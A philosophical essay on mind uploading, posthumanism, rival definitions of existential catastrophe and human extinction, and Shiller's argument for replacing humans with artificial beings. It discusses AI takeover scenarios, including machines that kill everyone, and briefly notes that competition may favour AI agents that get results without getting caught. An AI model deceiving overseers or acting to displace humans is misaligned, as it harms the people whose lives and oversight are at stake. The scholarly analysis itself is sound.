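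The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks an optimist should treat copying as division, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch does not. Chalmers instinctively leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would be happy to undergo it if the alternative were to carry on in an increasingly slow biological body.

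Other philosophers are just as divided. A 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, asked whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys them and rebuilds them elsewhere from new matter. Of those who replied, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that the traveller dies.

Schneider is much more pessimistic. Many transhumanists believe that a person is essentially a pattern of information, so whoever has the pattern is the person. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, published in Nautilus, she tests this belief on Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, he finds that he is still himself and still dying. The android has his pattern and believes that it is Jake, but only one of them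 can be. Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person trace a continuous path through space and time. This would identify the real Jake, but it would also mean that no one could survive by any kind of uploading.

Her 2008 paper also uses the gradual case, again replacing 1 per cent of neurons at a time, but draws the opposite conclusion to Chalmers's. If the fully artificial person at the end is a mere replica and the person after the first operation is not, there should be a critical percentage at which the person becomes a replica. Since naming one would be absurd, she concludes that something is deeply wrong with the pattern theory.

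This second argument is the weaker of the two. Some men are bald even though no single hair marks the boundary between bald and not bald. On Parfit's view, survival also comes in degrees, so we should expect no sharp threshold. The duplication problem is a serious objection to the claim that the android *is* Jake, but it has less force against the claim that the android has most of what matters in Jake's survival. That claim is little consolation to the man on the table, who is going to die, and Parfit and his critics still disagree about whether it should console him.

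Some methods would fall between gradual and instant transfer. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses a proposal by a researcher named Watanabe to connect half of a living brain to an artificial half, so that consciousness could merge across the two. This would preserve continuity of consciousness without replacing the brain neuron by neuron, the method Chalmers relies on and the blog post describes as a remote prospect.

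### Could becoming posthuman be good for the one who changes?

Uploading is one possible route to becoming posthuman. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom argues that most people now alive could benefit from becoming some kind of posthuman. He sets aside risk, cost and effects on society, and asks only whether the person who changes could be better off.

Bostrom begins with what people already want. In a survey he cites, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent later said that reaching 100 would be worth a strict regime of diet and exercise without smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspects that many people who claim not to want longer lives are imagining extra years of illness, and would take a pill that reliably kept them healthy.

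Bostrom also compares humans to a tribe that has always lived in one deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea. Even before anyone explores, it would be reasonable to suppose that so much land contains valuable things. Posthumans could live a far wider range of lives than humans can, so it would be surprising if the human range already contained all the best ones. Bostrom accepts that this is a reason to expect great value in the wider range but doesn't prove it is there. The wider range presumably also contains worse lives than any human has lived.

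The main objection is that somebody else would get the benefit. Bostrom illustrates this with Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man, and the composer Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may agree that Haydn has the better life, but if becoming Haydn means losing all his memories, goals and personality, Bloggs ceases to exist and gains nothing.

Bostrom replies that becoming posthuman need not be like that. The case for survival is strongest if the change adds capacities without removing any, happens slowly, and leaves the person able to still use the old capacities from time to time. The person should freely and competently choose each step. She should also keep her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change should fit the story she tells about her own life. He does not think every condition has to hold, since nobody demands as much of migration or religious conversion.

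The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that memories and plans cannot keep someone the same person for 200 years or more, so nobody now alive has a self-interested reason to want such a long life. Bostrom answers that he can easily imagine projects that would take centuries, that old people often remember their youth well, and that enhancement could improve memory too. Glannon's argument would also imply that small children should not want to grow up, because adults do not remember early childhood and toddlers do not make plans for their forties.

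Bostrom's best argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. If the standard of identity is loose enough that an infant survives becoming an adult, a person could also survive becoming posthuman. If the standard is so strict that neither survives, losing one's identity cannot be so terrible, because nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up. He says that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard a failure to do so as we now regard a child's failure to develop.

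The comparison has a weak point. An infant has hardly any projects or convictions to lose, whereas an adult has spent decades acquiring them. Bostrom partly recognises this. If Mr Bloggs is deeply committed to his wife, and she very much wants him not to become posthuman, the change could be bad for him overall. Bostrom treats him as a special case, since posthumans could keep most human commitments and might keep them better. That seems right for finishing a book, and less clear for a marriage in which only one partner now has the mind of an ordinary human. (Nicholas Agar's case against radical enhancement, which comes up later, turns on losses of this kind.)

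Bostrom's argument shows what is possible for people who choose their own changes at their own pace. It gives less support to the competitive future that Moravec imagined, in which uploads give up parts of themselves to keep up with rivals. They would be losing capacities instead of adding them, under pressure and perhaps in a hurry, which violates several of Bostrom's conditions.

### Roden's disconnection

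Bostrom defines posthumans by how much they can do. Roden defines them differently, and his account is neutral about whether they would be better than humans in any respect. They might gain powers for which humans have no concepts and lose some that humans prize. One of his examples is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective with great cognitive power whose individual members can barely reflect or act for themselves.

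He also rejects the idea that posthumans must lack some human essence. He starts from the "Wide Human", his term for the whole network of people, languages, cities, machines and institutions that depend on one another. To him, a wide human is anything that needs this network to keep functioning and also contributes to it, including mobile phones, toothbrushes and domesticated animals. Members of *Homo sapiens* are both wide humans and "narrowly" human.

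*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes posthumans as agents that came out of human social systems and became inhuman through a technological withdrawal from them. A robot is still a "wide human", or part of those systems, while its existence depends on the functions it has for people. If it could maintain itself and pursue its own ends without people, it would have disconnected.

The two definitions often conflict. Bostrom's woman who stays fit for five hundred years is still human by Roden's definition, as long as she goes to work and buys her food in shops. A self-sufficient population of fairly stupid machines could be posthuman by Roden's definition but not by Bostrom's. If everybody upgrades together, as in the gradual enhancement case, there may never be a disconnection, because society changes along with its members. Machines that kill all humans and carry on without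 them have disconnected. Roden's definition is therefore closer to the worry about replacement, which is about who runs the world and whether they still need people.

Roden argues that people have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because they have an interest in understanding what they may be about to create. He reasons that people ought to assess what their technology may lead to, but that radically alien posthumans might be impossible to assess until they emerge. The inference is shaky, because curiosity about a result is a poor reason to bring it about if nobody could undo it afterwards. Roden himself allows that some posthuman futures would lead to the rapid extinction of all humans.

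### A difference without a sharp line

A knee repair does not replace the patient, and machines that killed people would not be enhancing them. Between these extremes, the change can be gradual. The woman who changes by 1 per cent a year does not stop being herself in any particular year, and Roden's robot might still depend on people for spare parts long after it has stopped needing their electricity.

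Enhancement and replacement can be clearly different even though no sharp line separates them, just as midnight is dark even though dusk has no exact beginning. People who overlook this can make two opposite mistakes. One is to conclude that enhancement is objectionable from the start because it shades into replacement, which would imply that nobody should go to university. The other is to conclude that the end result must be harmless because each step is harmless.

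The distinction between enhancement and replacement can help compare changes even where it cannot set a threshold. A change is closer to enhancement if it adds more than it removes, if it happens slowly enough for people to reconsider, and if those who choose it are still there to enjoy it. A law that allowed enhancement up to some exact percentage of change would be arbitrary. A claim that humanity "continues" through its machines is incomplete unless the person making it says which of the four continuities they mean, because descent in Roden's wide sense can continue when nothing else does.

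## When replacement counts as extinction

Biologists use only one of the four continuities to decide whether a species is extinct, namely whether it has any living members. By that test, gradual enhancement would make *Homo sapiens* extinct, even if everyone involved were alive and happy with the result. Most philosophers who write about existential risk use wider definitions, under which the species could disappear without humanity going extinct. These definitions look similar, but several of the six cases count as catastrophes under some and not others.

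### Earth-originating intelligent life

By 2013, Bostrom had narrowed both halves of his 2002 definition of existential risk. The extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life now had to be "premature", and any lost potential had to be for "desirable future development". In a passage quoted in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, he also explained that he does not define humanity as a species because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". If people evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, that need not be a catastrophe.

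The 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four groups. In a *bang*, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly. In a *crunch*, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, which is the same outcome as the permanent standstill. A *shriek* is a posthuman future that realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value, as in Bostrom's later scenario of uploads that outsource their own thinking.

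One of his bangs fits the definition badly. He includes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device, but this machine would itself be intelligent and would come from Earth. If "life" includes machines, as it must for uploads to count as a continuation, then intelligent life would still exist after the machine had killed everyone. The 2013 wording covers this example, because turning the solar system into a calculating device is not a desirable development. It works less well for cases in which whatever kills everyone has a civilisation worth having.

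Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines that someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist. The upload copies itself, and the copies make themselves vastly more intelligent than any human while keeping the extremist's convictions. They destroy humanity, then settle space and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, by transhumanist standards, fulfilled its potential, so Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not cover the event. Torres calls this the problem of bad extinction and notes that Bostrom himself clearly regards the destruction of humanity by its own creations as an existential risk.

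Defining existential risk by the survival of *Homo sapiens* solves this problem but creates the opposite one, the problem of good extinction. Over millions of years, natural selection might turn people into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but hardly anyone would call that a disaster.

To solve both problems, Torres tentatively proposes that the group at risk should be the current population or any future population "that we care about". Replacement by the wiser species is then not a catastrophe, but replacement by the extremist uploads is, because they kill the current population. The proposal handles both examples only by leaving open who "we" are, and Larry Page and Samuel Butler would have cared about very different successors.

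### Moral agents and moral status

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He focuses on humans because they are the only known beings that respond to moral reasons and arguments, and he intends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls Ord's definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's.

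A moral agent can recognise reasons for and against an action and act on them. A being can be happy without this ability, as dogs can. Artificial successors could be intelligent and happy but pursue fixed goals that no moral argument could change. They would be Earth-originating intelligent life, but they would not obviously be moral agents or part of humanity as Ord defines it.

The Convergence Analysis post also distinguishes Earth-originating intelligent life from humanity's descendants. If humans died out and a new intelligent species later evolved on Earth, it would be Earth-originating but not descended from humanity. Bostrom has written that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future. The post's author therefore prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". The author also considers defining existential catastrophe as the loss of potential value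 anywhere in the universe, but rejects this because beings unrelated to humans might create value too. The author accepts that, under the preferred wording, an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad if other beings made good use of our part of the universe.

In a footnote to *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define "human" to cover *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including other species and non-biological beings. Moral status concerns how much a being matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby has it without being a moral agent, so this test differs from Ord's. Their definition lets Greaves and MacAskill count conscious digital minds as future people. They discuss artificial superintelligence in a section on lasting outcomes other than extinction, whereas Bostrom's 2002 paper classes it among the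 "bangs".

### Greaves's route from the species to expected value

Greaves begins with the simplest candidate, which defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species (her Candidate Definition 1.1). One fault is that humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe. If people lasted as long as physics allowed, their end would not be a catastrophe that anyone needed to plan for, so the definition has to count only premature extinction.

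Her other objection is that the species is the wrong thing to focus on. She argues that humans are special among the animals now on Earth because they have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and because their intelligence has let them raise their numbers and living standards and might let them settle other planets. If posthumans, artificial minds or a mutated competitor species with the same properties took over, that need not be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view".

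Defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would be better than defining it as the extinction of the human species, but it would still tie the definition to the wrong location. If Earth became uninhabitable while people thrived on other planets, that would not be an existential catastrophe. The death of everybody here should still count as one, even if aliens exist in some distant galaxy. Greaves arrives at Candidate Definition 1.2, the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

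"Sentient" means able to feel, and Bostrom's wording has no equivalent term. If the definition includes "sentient", the takeover by unconscious machines counts as extinction, without any need to argue about whether the machines' development is desirable.

A footnote in the paper raises a difficult case in which AI that feels nothing takes over, humans die out, and the AI then creates large numbers of happy beings. Greaves says this need not be an existential catastrophe, because what matters more fundamentally is that many beings with high well-being exist throughout the long future. But if those beings were not very bright, intelligent sentient life would have ended for good, and the event would be a catastrophe under 1.2. The takeover by unconscious machines in the test case is a total loss by her standards only because nobody ever feels anything again.

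Greaves mainly objects that 1.2 is too narrow. Nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to rule the world permanently and make most lives wretched. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Humans survive in all three examples, but the future contains far less well-being than it could have.

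Bostrom and Ord cover such cases with the word "potential", which Greaves finds hard to pin down. If potential means the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling has destroyed none of it, although the dictatorship surely ought to count. She concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On Greaves's preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. "Humanity" is short for Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. Leaving aside permanence, the condition is

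E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X))

E(now) is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is what it would be if the event occurred, and E(X) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. α is the "large fraction", which Greaves says one might set at 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

To see how this works, put immediate extinction at 0 and the expected value of the future at 100. With α at 90 per cent, an event counts if it permanently brings the expected value below 10. The takeover by unconscious machines brings it to 0. If the happy machines' civilisation were worth 80, their takeover would not count. If it were worth 250, the takeover would even qualify as an existential *eucatastrophe*, a term from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt for the mirror image of an existential catastrophe. Greaves defines it as an event that raises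 expected value by an amount comparable to, or greater than, everything the future was previously worth. (Her own possible examples are more appealing, and include human enhancement and friendly advanced AI.)

Describing the murder of eight billion people in this way sounds monstrous. The formula alone does not require it, because it leaves open what counts as valuable. Someone could hold that a civilisation founded on mass murder is worth far less than its total happiness suggests. On the total view, however, only well-being affects the value of the outcome, and eight billion deaths subtract little from the value of a very large future.

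In a generational replacement, people may not know whether their artificial offspring feel anything. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that they do at 70 per cent, and their future would be worth 100 if they do and nothing if they do not. Handing the world to them lowers the expected value of the future from 100 to 70, a loss well short of either threshold. By this definition, the handover is not an existential catastrophe relative to that evidence, even if the offspring are in fact unconscious and nobody ever feels anything again.

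Greaves also describes an alternative that measures the value actually lost. On that version, the handover has a 30 per cent chance of being an existential catastrophe, which seems a more natural way to describe such a gamble.

If humanity were replaced by offspring that felt nothing, the catastrophe would be the replacement itself, not a later proof that they felt nothing. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship that is secretly permanent. Its subjects' expectations collapse when they discover that they can never overthrow it, but the damage was done at the takeover. Her formula therefore uses counterfactual imaging, which adjusts probabilities only for what an event would cause, not for what it would reveal.

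### Four kinds of extinction, and a narrower humanity

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, mentions at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three: terminal, final and normative. Biologists also speak of phyletic extinction, in which a species disappears by evolving into another.

- **Phyletic extinction:** *Homo sapiens* changes until its descendants count as a new species, like the wiser species in the problem of good extinction. The line of descent does not break.
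- **Terminal extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, whatever comes afterwards. In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineers create posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining ordinary humans later die out.
- **Final extinction:** *Homo sapiens* disappears and leaves no successors, as when a pandemic kills everyone.
- **Normative extinction:** There are successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

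An AI that kills everyone to make paperclips causes terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the AI is a successor. Torres also classes this outcome as a normative extinction, since a universe of paperclips lacks what most people would want a successor to have.

Whether an extinction is normative depends on what one thinks successors ought to have. Finneron-Burns sets a demanding standard in *‘Humanity’*. She tests the everyday idea that humanity is all the humans there are against three scenarios. In the first, only one man and one woman survive a catastrophe, and they cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a global tyranny. Members of *Homo sapiens* are alive in all three, but she thinks humanity has ended.

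Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. If abilities and achievements alone defined humanity, it could continue without any humans, because uploads or conscious AI could reason, make art and flourish. She includes human bodies because she thinks many people would resist this conclusion, since they care about *humans* doing these things. On her account, the continuation of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction.

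This definition matches what many people fear about replacement, but it should not include flourishing. It would be strange to say that humanity no longer existed because people were suffering under a global tyranny.

### How the definitions apply to the six cases

"Yes" in the table means the case counts as extinction or as an existential catastrophe, whichever the writer is defining. The last row gives the kinds of extinction involved.

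| Definition | Gradual enhancement | Generational replacement | Takeover by flourishing machines | Takeover by unconscious machines | Permanent standstill | Extinction without successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the human species (1.1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finneron-Burns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Torres, 2015 proposal | No, if we care about the enhanced | No, if we care about the offspring | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
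| Greaves and MacAskill | No | No, if the offspring have comparable moral status | No, if the machines have it | Yes, if moral status requires feeling | No | Yes |
| Greaves, 1.2 | No | Only if the offspring feel nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bostrom, 2013 | No | No, if their future is desirable | No, if their future is desirable | Yes, if a future without feeling is undesirable | Yes | Yes |
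| Ord | No | No, if the offspring are moral agents with a good future | No, if the machines are moral agents with a good future | Yes, if a future without feeling has little value | Yes | Yes |
| Greaves, expected value | No, if the future stays about as good | Depends on the odds that they feel | No, if their future is about as good | Yes | Yes, if most expected value lay beyond today's level | Yes |
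| Torres's kinds | Phyletic, terminal | Terminal; normative if the offspring lack something essential | Terminal; normative if the machines lack something essential | Terminal, normative | None | Terminal, final |

Everyone agrees that a pandemic that killed all humans would count as extinction. Gradual enhancement counts only if being human requires membership of *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns uses "human" for members of that species, so her definition, read literally, excludes the enhanced people, however well they reason and flourish. A defender could relax the requirement to having a body descended from human ones. Gradual enhancement would then not count as extinction, but replacement by machines still would.

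The takeover by flourishing machines is the most troubling column. Under five of the definitions in the table, the killing of every human would not count as an extinction or an existential catastrophe, so long as the killers had good enough lives afterwards. These definitions concern what exists after the change, so the killing itself matters little or not at all. Torres's 2015 proposal is the only one in the table that counts both takeovers and can still leave out gradual enhancement and generational replacement, because it protects the people who are alive now as well as whichever successors are worth having.

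Some of the agreement about the unconscious takeover is conditional. Under Bostrom's 2002 wording, someone could claim that a brilliant machine civilisation had fulfilled the potential of intelligent life even though it felt nothing. The word "desirable" rules out that claim only for people who think a world without feeling has little or no value.

A standstill, in which humanity stays as it is now, can count as a catastrophe even though humanity does not go extinct while it lasts. In a passage that Torres quotes, Ord writes that keeping humanity as it is forever might mean giving up most of its potential. Figures that Greaves and MacAskill use show how large the loss could be. At ten billion lives a century, a million years would contain 10¹⁴ lives, while settling the solar system would allow an estimated 10²⁷, even without digital minds. A one-in-a-million chance of settlement would therefore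 add 10²¹ lives to the expected total, ten million times as many as the standstill contains.

On the total view, the standstill loses almost all the value the future could have held. But nobody in it dies sooner or lives worse than people do now, so someone who gives no weight to lives that never begin has little reason to call it a catastrophe. Greaves admits that her approach uses the badness of extinction as its benchmark, and that people who do not think extinction enormously bad would need a different benchmark.

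### If only emulated humans remain

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) raises a case between enhancement and replacement. Moravec imagined people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their own minds, and the economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which emulations, modified and selected for useful work, do most jobs. The question is whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but the emulations kept running.

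Replacement by emulations counts as extinction if "humanity" means the species, or human bodies that reason and flourish. It does not count under Greaves's definition 1.2, provided the emulations are conscious, or under Bostrom's definition, if their future is desirable. In Torres's terms, the extinction would be terminal but not final. In Hanson's economy, employers who kept modifying emulations for work might eventually remove whatever had made them count as humanity, and there might be no clear date on which humanity ended.

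Almost none of these definitions depends on whether the original people survive as their emulations. If Chalmers's optimism about gradual uploading is right, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without anyone dying. If Schneider's pessimism is right, every original person would be dead, replaced by copies who mistakenly believe they are those people. Greaves's 1.2 and the test of whether the species survives treat both outcomes alike. Someone deciding whether to upload would probably care more about whether they would survive than about the fate of the species.

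Critch and Krueger leave their question open. They suspect the answer makes little difference to most current approaches to existential safety, though they allow that it could become important. Leaving it open is reasonable for AI researchers trying to prevent a takeover, since a method that stops machines from killing people does not require a theory of what a human is, but it is less helpful once people start choosing to be replaced.

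Critch and Krueger distinguish AI systems that would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans from those that might lead humanity to extinction along a path on which people could have stopped at every point but never did. They call the second kind of extinction willful and mostly set it aside, advising readers to take "human extinction" in some places as shorthand for *involuntary* human extinction. By this distinction, both takeovers are involuntary, while generational replacement is willful, at least if people's choices are as free as the case supposes.

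### Agreeing only in words

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a short statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The statement did not specify whose extinction. Torres argues that most readers took it to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, whereas some notable signatories care only about final and normative extinction and would not mind losing the species if it left the right successors. (Torres goes further and accuses transhumanists of favouring human extinction, a charge that comes up later.)

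Torres is right that the words can hide a disagreement. Someone who wants the species to last and someone who looks forward to digital successors could both sign the statement, yet they would disagree about generational replacement and perhaps about the takeover by flourishing machines. But both oppose a pandemic that kills everyone. Both also oppose an AI that kills everyone and then makes paperclips, which is the danger that Torres says worries these signatories. People can cooperate against a threat for different reasons.

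Their cooperation would become difficult if the immediate danger passed. If governments could enforce a permanent, worldwide ban on creating posthumans, someone who wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* might consider it an excellent policy. By Bostrom's definition, the ban would be an existential catastrophe because it would bring about a crunch. This might dismay someone who donated to reduce "existential risk" in order to keep humans as they are.

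Defenders of the broad definitions can reply that no definition settles what is valuable. Greaves explains that people with different values can share a definition and still disagree. If two people who disagree about generational replacement define extinction by species, they will agree that it is an extinction and argue about whether it is bad. If they instead define existential catastrophe by loss of value, they will agree that any existential catastrophe would be terrible and argue about whether replacement is one. The disagreement is the same either way, and Greaves does not think that either definition is clearly better for discussion.

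The reply is correct, and it also applies to the narrow definitions. Finneron-Burns's definition does not prove that replacement by conscious machines would be wrong. She points out that people tend to build what they value about humans into their definition of humanity, and a definition chosen that way cannot be independent evidence for those values.

The word "extinction" can mislead when its meaning changes halfway through an argument. Someone might argue that extinction is terrible, that replacement by artificial offspring is extinction, and that the replacement would therefore be terrible. Readers accept the first premise because they are picturing a pandemic, but the second needs a definition of extinction under which nobody has to die early. Someone on the other side might argue that humanity would survive in its machines, so nothing would be lost. Humanity would survive under a definition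 that includes the machines, but any people the machines killed would still have lost their lives.

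## The argument for replacing humans with beings who live better

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if people become able to build artificial beings whose lives are much better than human lives, they should "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to those beings. Some other defenders of replacement avoid the charge of extinction by counting the machines as part of humanity, but Shiller accepts it. He considers only whether succession would be good, which predictions about evolution cannot settle, and does not claim, as Sutton does, that it is inevitable.

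His conclusion, which he calls the Artificial Replacement Thesis, rests on four premises:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that have every morally relevant trait of natural minds.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the vices and frailties that make human lives worse.
3. People should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so at a comparatively low cost to themselves, even if this changes who those generations are. (Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.)
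4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy, materials and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if they went to artificial beings.

Therefore, once such beings are possible, people should let the human race die out and devote the resources to creating and sustaining them.

The traits Shiller has in mind include consciousness, creativity, the capacity for happiness and whatever free will humans have. He thinks that an artificial being with the right design could fall in love or write a novel about its doubts. He assumes this and offers only a brief supporting argument, that if neurons control human behaviour and engineers can replicate what neurons do, they should be able to build something that acts as humans do. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) also hold that there could be AIs that differ from humans in no morally relevant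 respect. But their claim is about which beings are possible, and someone could accept it and still doubt that engineers would ever find the right design, or know that they had found it.

The premise about vices starts from the fact that evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. People age, want things they cannot have, give in to temptations they later regret, and treat each other cruelly. Shiller sees no reason to pass any of this on. But he assumes that designers can make whatever beings they choose. If Hendrycks is right, competition will favour artificial agents that get results without getting caught, and a developer who wanted to make kind and contented ones might lose business. The premise therefore requires someone who has the technical skill and is also in a position to use it for the good of the beings themselves.

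### From not harming the future to benefiting it

The argument's main moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle. Shiller starts from the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which more people accept, rather than from the total view or any other theory of population ethics. The Future Nonmaleficence Principle forbids a generation to improve its own life when the loss to later generations would be far greater, even if its choice affects who is born later. Hardly anyone thinks it would be fine to keep heating the planet for economic gain on the grounds that the victims would otherwise never have existed.

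Shiller then argues that there is no good way to distinguish this ban on harming from a requirement to benefit. He is suspicious of the obvious distinction, between doing harm and merely allowing it. He thinks much of its appeal comes from the separate distinction between intending a result and foreseeing it, but neither of his principles mentions intentions.

Another possible distinction is between lowering people's well-being and failing to raise it. The non-identity problem makes this distinction very hard to apply. If the choice is between a population at well-being 5 and a population of different people at 9, choosing the first lowers nobody's well-being. A ban on lowering well-being applies here only if it means a ban on choosing the lower level, and obeying that ban means choosing the higher one.

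One could also try to measure harm and benefit against the course history was already taking. Shiller replies that it is not obvious such a course exists when the whole shape of the future depends on a choice.

He also argues that benefits to future people must have some moral weight. Nearly every policy with large effects on the distant future will do some good and some harm, so if only the harms counted, nearly all such policies would be forbidden.

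This last argument is correct but proves less than Shiller needs. Suppose harms count three times as much as benefits. A policy with benefits of 9 and harms of 2 is still worthwhile, because the harms count as only 6. Someone can therefore approve of ordinary mixed policies and still think that failing to improve the future is much less serious than damaging it. But unequal weights would not defeat the case for replacement. Shiller expects the gain to be very large and to recur in every later generation, so a third of it would still be enormous.

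A stronger objection to Shiller's argument is that each generation may owe its successors only decent lives, and that anything more is generosity. Wrecking the climate would then be wrong because it leaves people below that threshold, but declining to build a utopia would not be. This view explains why causing global warming is wrong just as well as Shiller's principle does, without implying that we should replace humans who live decent lives with artificial beings who live better ones. But it also implies that a generation could inherit a splendid world, use most of it up for fun, and leave a merely decent one without doing anything wrong. People who cannot accept that will find Shiller's view somewhat appealing.

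### What the thesis permits

Shiller says that replacement must not be imposed on people against their wishes and that nobody has to commit suicide. Each generation might be much smaller than the last, or people might have artificial offspring instead of biological ones. The last humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He does not want to bar anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacement is an obligation. He claims only that it would be the "good and decent" thing for the species to do.

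Shiller is therefore recommending something very close to the generational replacement case, and his limits exclude both takeovers. But it is doubtful that these limits follow from the Future Beneficence Principle. He says the principle supports replacement only if humans could die out in relative comfort, because the harm to them must be *comparatively* small. But one generation's misery could also be small compared with a utopia that might last for millions of years. To reliably exclude a painful or forced extinction, he needs independent rules about what people may do to each other. He mentions a right to reproductive autonomy as a possible rule but does not develop it.

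That right also makes human extinction less likely. Suppose that nine people in ten choose artificial offspring, while the remaining 800 million insist on human children, have three per couple, and raise them to feel the same way. Their numbers would grow by half in each generation, reaching about 9.1 billion after six generations. Children often reject their parents' attitudes, and the human population might run short of land well before then. Still, only the people who refuse would have human children, so under a voluntary programme the remaining humans would tend to come from the families least willing to take part.

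In a footnote, Shiller suggests that a stronger thesis is about as plausible as his own, namely that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial beings. Wild animals lead desperate and uncertain lives, and he thinks it would be good to replace those lives with excellent ones. Many readers will see this as a reason to doubt his premises, since the suggestion follows naturally from them.

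### Improving humans instead

Shiller replies to three objections. The one he finds least threatening is that imperfection makes lives better, since people value overcoming obstacles and an effortless life might be happy but meaningless. He grants much of this but argues that humans would be extraordinarily lucky to have the ideal amount of misery already. He also points out that nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some weaknesses do improve a life, designers could include them, building beings who die, gamble or fail at romance in whatever proportion is best.

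He also considers the objection that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. He answers that artificial beings could differ from each other far more than humans do, and that it may be unfair to create people who are worse off merely for variety. If the species itself has value, he argues, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve it. He adds that humans have done great damage to natural diversity, and that it would be better to run an artificial population on part of the Earth's resources and return the rest to nature. This last suggestion is hard to reconcile with his footnote about eradicating the animals.

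The most important objection is that humans could improve instead of being replaced. If medicine can cure disease and postpone death, and genetic changes can reduce cruelty and despair, there may be no need for successors. Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a short blog post, makes the related argument against Shiller that humans have been living better by becoming more artificial ever since they invented language and writing, which everyone still has to learn. Shiller could agree about the past, so this doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that humans can become more artificial without going extinct.

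Shiller's first answer is that building new beings will most likely be easier than improving humans. The human body did not evolve to be easy to repair. A person's character comes from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may create a worse one. He adds that we are progressing much faster towards artificial intelligence than towards curing people's emotional troubles.

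The last comparison is unfair. Getting better at solving problems does not make machines better at enjoying their lives, and the argument depends on enjoyment. Shiller should compare making humans happier with making artificial beings happy, and he reports no progress on the latter. The two tasks also overlap, since anyone who knew enough to design a mind capable of joy and friendship would know a good deal about why human minds so often fall short of them. Knowing what is wrong does not always show how to fix it, so he may still be right that a fresh start would be easier, but he is guessing about two technologies that do not yet exist.

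He also answers that human bodies use too many resources. Even if enhancement made human lives as good as possible, and took no longer than replacement, people would still need food, space and possessions. Agriculture already covers a large part of the Earth's surface. Artificial beings that needed no organic material could use the same resources much more efficiently.

An example with invented figures shows how much of the argument this answer could preserve. Suppose the available resources can support either 10 humans at well-being 5 or 100 artificial beings at well-being 9, and that enhancement would raise the humans to 9 with few extra resources.

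| Population | Number | Well-being of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as they are | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Enhanced humans | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Artificial beings | 100 | 9 | 900 |

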